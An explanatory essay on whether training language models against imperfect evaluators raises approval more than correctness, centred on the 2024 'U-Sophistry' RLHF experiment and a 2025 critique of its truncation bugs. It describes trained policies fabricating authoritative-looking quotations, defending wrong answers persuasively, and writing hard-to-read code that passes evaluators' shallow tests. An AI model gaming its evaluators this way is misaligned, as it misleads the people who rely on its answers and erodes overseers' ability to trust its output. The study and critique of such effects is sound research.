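# Does Optimizing Against Evaluators Make AI Models More Persuasive Than Correct?

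## How approval can rise without correctness

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by grading them. The model writes answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Graders make mistakes, so scores can rise because the model is right more often or because its wrong answers have become harder to reject. Nobody can tell which has happened from the score alone.

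### The policy, the evaluator and the score

The *policy* is the model that developers train or select, and it writes the answers, arguments or plans. The *evaluator* is the person or model that scores them. It may be a paid rater, a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, or an *LLM judge*, which is a second language model instructed to decide whether an answer is correct or good. LLM judges are cheap to run, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice of running one over a set of answers and reporting the fraction it marks "correct".

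The standard way to train a policy on human judgement is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. People cannot grade every answer a policy writes during training, so developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. They adjust it until its scores rank the pairs roughly as the raters did. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If an AI evaluator replaces the human raters, the method is called *RLAIF*. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then inherits the blind spots of the supervising model.

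A developer can also optimize against an evaluator without training anything. In *best-of-N*, the policy writes N answers to one prompt, say 1,000, and the developer keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, whether or not that score reflects correctness.

*Reward hacking* means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires performance on the true objective to get worse. The looser definition fits better here because a policy can become more misleading while its accuracy stays the same.

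### The approval identity

Suppose the evaluator says yes or no to each answer, and someone else can check the truth. Four quantities describe the result:

- *Correctness* is the share of answers that are right by a check the evaluator does not have.
- *Approval* is the share that the evaluator accepts.
- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts.

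Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so approval is the sum of two pieces:

$$\text{approval} = \text{correctness} \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{correctness}) \times \text{FPR}$$

Lee and colleagues derive this equation from the law of total probability, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) starts from the same equation. Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

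Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and an evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so approval is 70%. If training raises the two acceptance rates to 95% and 65% while the policy still gets 60 answers right, the evaluator accepts 57 right answers and 26 wrong ones, and approval rises to 83%. If training instead raises correctness to 75% and leaves the acceptance rates unchanged, approval reaches only 77.5%. A developer who looked only at approval would ship the policy whose correctness had not improved.

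| Case | Correctness | TPR | FPR | Approval | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 40% | 70% | 16 | 77% |
| Only the rates rise | 60% | 95% | 65% | 83% | 26 | 69% |
| Only correctness rises | 75% | 90% | 40% | 77.5% | 10 | 87% |
| Correctness and FPR both rise | 70% | 90% | 60% | 81% | 18 | 78% |

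Rearranging the identity shows why correctness is such a slow way to earn approval:

$$\text{approval} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{correctness}$$

At the starting rates, turning a wrong answer into a right one adds only half an approval on average, because the evaluator would have accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time anyway. The policy would need 86 right answers out of 100 to reach 83% approval through correctness alone. The gain from raising the false positive rate depends on how many answers are wrong. Each extra percentage point adds 0.4 points of approval when 40 answers in 100 are wrong, but only 0.05 when 5 are. The incentive to raise it is therefore greatest on tasks where the policy is often wrong and the evaluator can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

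The *approval gap* is the difference between approval and correctness. In the example, it starts at 10 points, widens to 23 when only the rates rise, and narrows to 2.5 when only correctness rises. A gap alone doesn't prove anything about training, because an imperfect evaluator can produce one without it. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its approval rate overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%. The question here therefore depends on how the gap changes under optimization, and why.

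### What a study has to show

To support the claim, an experiment must show approval rising more than correctness. This cannot happen if TPR and FPR stay constant, because the factor multiplying correctness, TPR minus FPR, is at most one. So if approval rises more than correctness, at least one of the two rates has gone up.

Approval can rise without misleading anybody if the policy explains its right answers more clearly, which raises the true positive rate. In the example, a rise in that rate from 90% to 100% would take approval from 70% to 76%. *Persuasiveness*, how often the evaluator accepts what an output argues for whether or not it is true, covers both true and false positives. The false positive rate is the concern, so a study has to measure it separately. False positives also harm training, because each one rewards the policy for a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward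 Stronger Models* (2026) makes this point about reward labels, and reports that false positives made up at least 70% of judges' errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats it covers.

A higher false positive rate also doesn't show that wrong answers have become more convincing, unless the wrong answers before and after training are comparable. Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong answers contain blatant mistakes and 20 contain subtle ones, and the evaluator accepts 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. It then accepts 16 of the 40, which is the original 40%. If training fixes every blatant mistake and changes nothing else, the false positive rate rises to 70%, even though the policy has improved and the remaining wrong answers are no more convincing than before. Researchers can guard against this by comparing questions that the policy gets wrong both before and after training,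 or by keeping the wrong answer constant and varying only the text around it.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 LLM judges that can read images on the same wrong answers with and without an explanation. An ordinary plausible explanation lowered the average rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and an explanation written to persuade lowered it by 12.5, so deliberate persuasion had no additional effect. Judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text offered no support for the answer. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The comparison involved no training, but it establishes that the false positive rate can change substantially on identical errors, which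 is what training would have to exploit.

The measurements before and after training must use the same evaluator. Otherwise, a change in the rates might come from the evaluator rather than the policy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a sense of the size of the problem. On one benchmark for judges, swapping the order of two answers flipped the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, at a rate of 0.320, and those of the stronger MiniMax models at 0.117 to 0.147. The same problem arises with human raters, since a new group, or the same group with more time, amounts to a different evaluator. Developers may still refresh the reward model during training, provided that one fixed evaluator is used for the before-and-after comparison.

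Even a fixed evaluator's error rates can change with the model it judges. Fiedler measured one judge, Mistral Large, on biology questions answered by two models. The difference between its true and false positive rates was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Rates measured on one model can therefore be badly wrong for another, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons, using another model's rates reversed the sign of the estimated difference in accuracy. Training in effect produces a new model, so experimenters have to measure both rates again afterward.

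The remaining safeguard is a control run with an *oracle reward*, which comes from the true answer and replaces the evaluator's score while everything else in the recipe stays the same. Without this control, flat correctness could mean either that the evaluator rewarded the wrong thing or that the recipe was too short or too weak to teach the task under any reward. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics against frozen LLM judges. Before training, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers, then kept the threshold fixed. Accuracy on held-out problems did not detectably improve for either policy. With the oracle reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of improvement under the judge can be attributed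 to the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy may have had nothing to do with the judge.

An oracle run, which bases the reward on the truth, can also help explain a rise in the false positive rate. If wrong answers become just as convincing in that run, optimizing against the evaluator did not cause the change.

### Three claims that people run together

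If a policy is sometimes wrong, and some wrong answers get past the evaluator more easily than others, shifting toward the more convincing ones raises its score. *Sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, is one easy way to do this. This incentive doesn't guarantee that training will make convincing errors more common, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already writes occasionally, and on some tasks the right answer may be easier to stumble on than a convincing wrong one.

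Only experiments can establish that the effect occurs in ordinary training. In these experiments, the policy should have no instruction to deceive, the reward should resemble one that developers use, and the evaluator should have roughly the time and information that evaluators have in practice. An experiment in which a model is instructed to argue for a falsehood, or the judge is unusually gullible, can show that the effect is possible while providing little evidence of how common it is.

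**The effect outweighs the gain in correctness.** In this case, the answer to the report's question may depend on what one measures. In the last row of the table, correctness rises from 60% to 70% and the false positive rate from 40% to 60%, which raises approval from 70% to 81%. If the change in correctness is counted first, it accounts for 5 of the 11 points and the higher false positive rate for 6; in the other order, the split is 3 and 8. Most of the rise in approval is therefore spurious, and the evaluator now accepts 18 wrong answers per 100 instead of 16. Yet 78% of accepted answers are right, up from 77%, so someone who relies on them is very slightly better off. Approval and correctness figures alone are not enough to tell whether accepted answers have become more reliable.

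### Where the prediction came from

Paul Christiano raised this concern before the experiments, in *What failure looks like* (2019), a LessWrong post that contrasted easily measured goals with hard-to-measure ones. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep whichever works, but this trial and error does not help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. Christiano's list of such pairs began with persuading a person versus helping that person find out what is true, an example he credited to Wei Dai. He expected machine learning to widen the gap between how well the two kinds of goal can be pursued, because it can search through many more strategies. In the comments, he imagined AI systems that choose actions predicted to lead to videos people would rate as acceptable, and suggested that the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong.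 He argued from incentives and did not estimate how often or how strongly the effect would appear.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2023, supplied curves. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original, the gold score followed

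$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ captures the early gains, $\beta$ captures how quickly further optimization eats into them, and each method has its own values of both. For best-of-N the peak falls at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results at N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimization before the gold score turned down.

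*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) showed that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence budget or of $\log M$, whichever is smaller, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

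These curves measure how far a reward model departs from its labels. Christiano's prediction also concerns errors in the labels themselves, which occur when people approve of something false. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their setup and cited an earlier case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. Measuring these errors requires human evaluators and questions with known answers, and Wen and colleagues used both in 2024.

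## The 2024 experiment on training with modelled human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small language models with RLHF and paid people to judge the models' answers before and after training. They report that approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and that evaluators accepted far more of the wrong answers. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup could account for much of the effect.

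### Three rewards and "U-Sophistry"

The experiment depends on keeping apart three scores that the same answer can receive:

- The *oracle reward*, $R^*$, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Finding this out can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training on a large scale.
- The *human reward*, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of one person with limited time.
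- The *training reward*, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a cheap automatic imitation of the human reward. Training normally uses only this score.

Wen and colleagues expected errors in one score to carry over to the next. People in a hurry tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model fitted to their ratings scores such answers higher, and a policy trained on that reward model learns to produce them. If people share the weaknesses that the policy has learned to exploit, they too will accept its wrong answers.

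That last step could easily fail. The policy never receives a human verdict during training, so it might learn a trick that raises $R^{\text{train}}$ but looks ridiculous to any person. Earlier cases of reward hacking were often easy for people to spot and reject. One program trained to play a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit the same targets, and a summarization model trained on an automatic score wrote summaries that people could barely read. Testing whether tricks learned against a model of people also work on people requires human evaluators.

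Wen and colleagues were looking for an effect they call *U-Sophistry*, short for unintended sophistry, in which a model becomes better at misleading evaluators although its developers did nothing to encourage this. "Unintended" refers to the developers, and the term doesn't imply that the model plans to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues contrast it with *I-Sophistry*, where researchers produce misleading behaviour on purpose by telling a model to deceive, fine-tuning it on malicious examples or designing a reward that encourages cheating.

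### Tasks and training

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Each question had four options, and Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. Three to five people working without a time limit had already settled which option was correct. The policy had to pick an option and write an argument for it.

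The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. The policy had to write a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

The reading policy was Llama 2 and the programming policy was DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate worked examples, 531 for reading and 2,148 for programming. They then trained both with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small.

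They carried out three training runs, each with a different $R^{\text{train}}$:

- **QuALITY, task-specific reward.** They fitted a reward model to human verdicts on QuALITY answers and arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a study of debate. The training set had 8,525 examples.
- **QuALITY, general reward.** They fitted a reward model to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better reply. Developers widely use these votes to rank and advertise their models.
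- **APPS, two easiest tests.** No large collection of human verdicts on programs existed, so they wrote a rule instead. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests for the problem, meaning the two that the largest number of programs from the initial policy could pass.

The programming rule was based on a pilot study in which evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The resulting reward matched human verdicts somewhat better than the oracle reward did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49), and almost as well as one human matched another (0.63). Unlike the QuALITY runs, the programming run has no learned reward model. It tests what happens when a policy trains against a known habit of shallow checking.

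### How people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task, and 20 people, mostly computer science or electronic engineering students, for the programming task. They tested each person on ten items and kept 35 readers and 10 programmers. They dismissed readers who were very inaccurate, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and programmers who seemed to be using ChatGPT or who wrote careless tests. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than typical raters.

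The evaluators judged answers from the initial and trained policies on 250 questions per task. They did not know which policy had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. Readers had 3 minutes to decide which option was correct, with the passage in front of them. Reading 3,700 words takes about 15 minutes, so they could search the passage for support but could not read it all. Programmers had 10 minutes, and could write their own tests and run the program on them. These limits are generous compared with Chatbot Arena, where people may spend about a minute on a vote, but tight for the difficulty of the tasks. The experiment did not vary the time limit or the skill of the evaluators, so it does not show how much smaller the effect would be if the answers were checked more carefully.

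Each evaluator reported 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% confidence that the answer was correct. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so an "unsure" rating of 50% counted as a rejection. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, which gave them a reason to look for the truth. The bonuses for the programming task also encouraged them to overstate their confidence. A verdict at full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, compared with $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. An evaluator who thought a verdict had a 60% chance of being right would therefore expect $5.80 from claiming full confidence and $3.20 from claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that readers should not treat the confidence figures as probabilities.

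The choice of questions affects the false positive rate. The 250 questions included 200 that the initial and trained policies both got right or both got wrong, in balanced numbers, and 50 that only one policy got right. Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and error rates for a typical question, but they calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both policies got wrong.

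The comparison is very clean on QuALITY because each question had only two options. If both policies were wrong, they had chosen the same option and only their arguments differed, so a higher false positive rate cannot come from the trained policy choosing subtler wrong answers. The comparison is looser on APPS, since two wrong programs for the same problem can be wrong in different ways and to different degrees.

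### Approval, errors and false positives

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS, two easiest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
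| p-value for the rise in error rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The error rate is the share of all verdicts in which the evaluator accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. After training on the task-specific reward, it reached 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Wen and colleagues describe correctness as barely changing and report a fall of 1.8 points for the general-reward run. Chandna and colleagues put correctness in that run at about 52% before training and 50% after, which is roughly what guessing between two options would achieve. Evaluators were not much better than chance at noticing wrong answers. Because the policy was wrong about half the time, each extra point on the false positive rate adds about half a point of approval under the approval identity.

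The reported changes also make it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. The approval gap equals the wrong answers that evaluators accepted minus the right answers that they rejected. The error rate equals the sum of the same two quantities. Adding the two equations gives, as a share of all answers,

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \frac{\text{error rate} + \text{approval gap}}{2}$$

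In the general-reward run, approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, widening the gap between them by 11.2 points. The evaluators' error rate rose by 7.4 points. Out of every 100 answers, evaluators therefore accepted about 9.3 more wrong ones after training and only 0.1 more right ones.

The same calculation is rougher for the other runs because it needs an exact figure for the change in correctness. Assuming correctness did not change, evaluators in the programming run accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100, which again accounts for nearly all of the rise in approval. Under the same assumption, evaluators in the task-specific run accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 5 more right ones. These two kinds of mistake partly cancel in the approval rate, so its rise of 6.0 points understates how much worse the evaluators' judgement became.

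Each false positive rate is based on roughly 100 questions, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way if every answer received one verdict. Increases of 18 to 24 points are probably too large to be sampling noise, but the true increases could be considerably larger or smaller.

On QuALITY, the evaluators also more often declared a wrong answer correct with 100% confidence. On APPS, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. The confidence ratings are the weakest of the measurements because of the bonus scheme.

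*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how policies respond to their rewards, interprets the result as the policy jumping suddenly to a persuasive style because a flawed reward made that style optimal. Wen and colleagues compared human verdicts only at the start and end of training, so their results fit a gradual drift equally well.

### Checks on the evaluators

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the higher error rates by comparing each person's error rate on the initial policy with the same person's rate on the trained one. In every run, most people made more errors with the trained policy. The p-values in the table come from a paired t-test and give the probability of a rise at least this large if training had made no difference to these evaluators. The QuALITY results are fairly strong by this measure. The programming result only just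 meets the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though nine of the ten programmers got worse, because the sample was small.

On APPS, evaluators did not try less hard on the trained policy's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both policies, but this is weak evidence of equal effort because the limit would have stopped anyone who wanted more time for the trained policy's arguments.

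### The oracle-reward control

To test whether the training reward had caused the problem, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with $R^*$. The QuALITY policy was now rewarded only for choosing the correct option, and the APPS policy only for passing every unit test. Human evaluators judged the results on a random 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose on both tasks. Approval rose slightly at most, and fell in one case. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under $R^{\text{train}}$. On APPS, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Because the runs differed in their reward, this is good evidence that the flaws in $R^{\text{train}}$ caused the larger increase in convincing errors.

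The programming control supports that conclusion better than the reading control does. In the programming task, the answer consists only of the program, so the oracle reward scored everything the evaluators saw. On QuALITY, it scored the chosen option and ignored the argument. Nothing in training improved the arguments, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. The reading control therefore compares arguments trained to win approval with arguments that were hardly trained at all. It doesn't show what would happen under a reward that scored arguments and was also accurate about correctness.

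The control also cannot show that human judgement is to blame. $R^{\text{train}}$ departs from the truth partly because people make mistakes and partly because it imitates people imperfectly, and switching to $R^*$ removes both problems. Wen and colleagues interpret their results as a policy exploiting human weaknesses, but separating the two sources of error would require training against a reward that reproduces the evaluators' verdicts more exactly.

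### How the wrong answers changed

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs alongside the evaluators' comments. On QuALITY, both the initial and trained policies made up evidence, but the trained policy's was more relevant and looked more authoritative, while the initial policy's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On one question about open-access journals, both policies defended the same wrong option. The initial policy gave a general argument about publishing costs, while the trained one produced what looked like quotations from the article, with precise dollar figures, and the evaluator cited these statistics as a reason for agreeing. In other cases, the trained policy picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option.

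The trained policy also argued more consistently. It usually defended the same option throughout, while the initial policy sometimes ended by defending the other option, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject its answer. Fallacies in the trained policy's reasoning were also harder to see. In the general-reward run, evaluators accepted almost exactly as many right answers after training as before, so the greater consistency doesn't seem to have helped them recognize right answers, which would have been a real improvement.

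Wrong programs from the initial policy typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, the policy could produce wrong programs that passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although those tests were not used in training. These programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that do one job) and more complicated branching, so evaluators struggled to follow the logic and relied on their tests instead. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

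Some of these changes may be partial progress on the task. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained policy's version passed 44.7% of the benchmark's tests and the initial policy's version passed 34.2%, so the more convincing program was also somewhat closer to being right. In another pair, the evaluator rejected the initial policy's program, which passed 58.3% of the tests, and accepted the trained policy's, which passed 26.8%. Wen and colleagues measured the loss of readability across the wrong programs, but they illustrate most of the other changes with selected examples and do not report how common each was.

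Developers often guard against reward hacking by reading a few outputs themselves. Wen and colleagues point out that this may fail here, because developers are human evaluators too and the same answers could convince them. One automated alternative is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A probe had scored 99.3% at detecting deliberately implanted deception in another model (50% is chance), but a similar one did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

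## The failed replication and what it leaves standing

Chandna and colleagues posted their critique on LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and ICLR (2026) published a version on its blogpost track on 27 April 2026. Lukas Fluri began the work in 2024 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Aaryan Chandna later led the experiments, with Micah Carroll advising. They had planned to reuse the 2024 code to study feedback from AI evaluators, and began by repeating the QuALITY run with the general reward model.

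The first results from Chandna and colleagues matched those of Wen and colleagues. The reward model's score rose during training while accuracy slipped slightly. But the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The released starting checkpoint, which had only been trained to imitate examples, already answered B 88.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known about this, and it led Chandna and colleagues to search the code for a cause.

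### What the training code left out

Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, but that limit is 8.5 times the code's. To measure the effect, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. GPT-4o judged that the shortened version failed to settle 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These figures may be somewhat high, because the prompt asked whether the shortened text settled the answer "unambiguously", so a passage that merely favoured one option would have failed.

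A policy that got every answerable question right and tossed a coin on the others would score 56% or 57%. The 2024 policy started at about 52%, so training had very little room to improve its correctness.

During training, the reward models received a question, two options and an argument, but none of the story, so they had nothing to check the argument against. An evaluator that cannot check an argument accepts it about as often when it is wrong as when it is right, unless one option looks more plausible on its face. Its true and false positive rates are then nearly equal, so by the approval identity, being right adds almost nothing to the policy's score. The policy usually could not find the right answer anyway, but it could still raise its score by writing arguments that would win acceptance for either option.

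The code for the programming task also truncated its inputs, though less severely. It limited both problem statements and the policy's programs to 384 tokens. This cut off about 30% of the problem statements by one of the critics' counts and about 35% by another. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on program length encouraged dense code, which people find harder to read, and that missing instructions may have encouraged complicated programs that tried to cover every possibility. Both could plausibly explain the loss of readability that Wen and colleagues reported.

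The limits are a less convincing explanation for the rise in false positives. The false positive rate on programs rose much less in the control run with the oracle reward. If that run used the same limits, the limits alone cannot explain the difference. The two-test reward, which copied the evaluators' reliance on easy tests, is a more direct explanation. Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if truncation accounted for most of the programming effect.

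### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues then changed three things in the general-reward QuALITY run:

- They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
- They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read 128,000 tokens.
- They rewrote the prompts. The policy now had to reason before choosing an option, where the 2024 policy had chosen first and argued afterwards. The new prompts also described a checker that marked each quotation as verified or unverified against the story, and told the reward model to distrust unverified ones.

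Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. The policy also stopped favouring one letter so heavily.

Part of that gain may come from learning to finish an answer. The critics' accuracy starts at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and dips during the first 75 training steps. The researchers attribute the dip to responses that ran out of space before reaching a final choice. Still, guessing would give only about 50% accuracy even if every answer were finished, so an accuracy of 72% shows that the critics were using the story.

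The repaired run is good evidence that training on a model of human preferences can raise correctness substantially on this task. No people judged the remaining wrong answers, so we don't know whether they became more convincing. If the human false positive rate had risen as it did in the 2024 run, from 46.7% to 70.2%, evaluators would have accepted about 24 of the 51 wrong answers per 100 before training and about 20 of the 28 after. The gain in correctness would have outweighed the gain in persuasiveness, even though the remaining errors would have been much harder to catch.

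### The ablation

Because three things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or reverses one change to measure its effect. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and stopped giving the reward model the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the critics still reported no reward hacking.

| | Stories cut for the policy and withheld from the reward model | Full stories for both |
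|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy near chance, no reward hacking by the critics' definition | Reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row isolates the story's effect on accuracy, which is very large. On reward hacking, the table contradicts the critics' claim that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. If missing information were enough to cause the hacking, it should have appeared whenever the stories were cut. But by the critics' definition, there was no hacking with the new model and prompts, even when the stories were cut. The cuts may still have been necessary for the original result, but testing that would require the run in the table's empty cell. Llama 2 cannot read most of the stories in full, so a practical version would use Llama 3.1 with the full stories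 and the original prompts. That would still leave the effect of the model untested.

Chandna and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They did not separate the effects of the new model and the new prompts, and argue that the 2024 result looks fragile whichever was responsible. That is a reasonable inference about the reward model's score, but it is a different criticism from saying that the bugs caused everything. In *Position*, which Fluri co-wrote, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many misalignment studies need stronger evidence. One weakness they identify, insufficient causal interventions, also applies to the ablation.

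The new prompts may also have made the ablation a milder test. Fabricated quotations were among the 2024 policy's most effective tricks. Chandna and colleagues describe the ablation as their new setup with the two cuts restored, which implies that the quotation checker was still running. If so, the ablation's reward model could identify fake quotations without seeing the story, unlike the 2024 reward model.

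A larger problem is the definition of reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the training reward goes up and accuracy goes down. Wen and colleagues had predicted something broader, that the policy would improve a lot on the training reward without improving on the oracle reward, and flat accuracy is enough to meet that prediction. The stricter test also depends on a very small difference, because accuracy in the original run fell by only about two points, from just above chance to chance.

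It therefore matters whether the reward rose in the ablation. Chandna and colleagues show the ablation in one of four plots. In a note on the plots' scale, they write that the reward curves show only that the reward increased over training, and they make no exception for the ablation. If the note does cover the ablation, the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, which is the pattern that Wen and colleagues predicted. That still wouldn't prove that the policy had become more misleading, because the reward could have risen as the policy learned to complete its answers or to quote accurately. Only a measurement of the false positive rate would distinguish these explanations, so the ablation leaves open whether the effect disappeared.

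### What the 2024 paper disclosed

Chandna and colleagues write that the 2024 paper never mentions the truncation or the reward model's limited information. They are right about the truncation, but they overlook an appendix table where Wen and colleagues list the inputs to each stage of training. The inputs listed for the task-specific reward model are the question, the options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the passage.

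But a reader could hardly have understood the setup from that table. It lists no passage for the policy either, even though the code gave the policy the start of one. For the general reward model, it describes the Chatbot Arena training data but not the input the model received when it scored QuALITY arguments. The main text explains that the human evaluators had the passage and that the training reward stood in for human judgement, so readers would naturally assume that the reward model had the passage too. Wen and colleagues disclosed one omission in an appendix without explaining it, and its consequences for their conclusions were easy to miss.

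### The reply, and evaluators who cannot check

The LessWrong version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that the ICLR version omits. They defend the truncation as common in popular reinforcement-learning software, including the trlx library they used. They add that leading laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies cannot. This shows that truncation happens, but not that developers commonly train a model on questions that truncation has made unanswerable, which would defeat the purpose of the training.

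Their defence of withholding the story from the task-specific reward model is stronger. They did so to imitate supervision by people with limited time, who cannot check a long article either. Their human results give this some support, since evaluators misjudged 41–43% of the initial policy's answers even with the passage in front of them. Guessing would have produced an error rate of 50%.

But a small ability to check is different from none. When about half the answers are right, the error rate is the average of FPR and 1 − TPR, so

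$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - 2 \times \text{error rate}$$

For the initial policy, hurried readers were about 18 percentage points more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one in the general-reward comparison, and 14 points more likely in the task-specific one. A reward model that reproduced those readers' verdicts would have given the policy a weak incentive to be right, while a reward model without the story gave it almost none. The QuALITY runs therefore trained a policy against an evaluator that could not check answers against the story, then measured the result on evaluators who could check a little. The programming run is different because its two-test reward could check answers, but only superficially.

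The task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts from Khan and colleagues' human judges, who had not seen the full story either. The 2024 paper's first author gave this as the reason for withholding the story from the reward model. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges had help the reward model lacked, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some formats, a second model arguing the other side.

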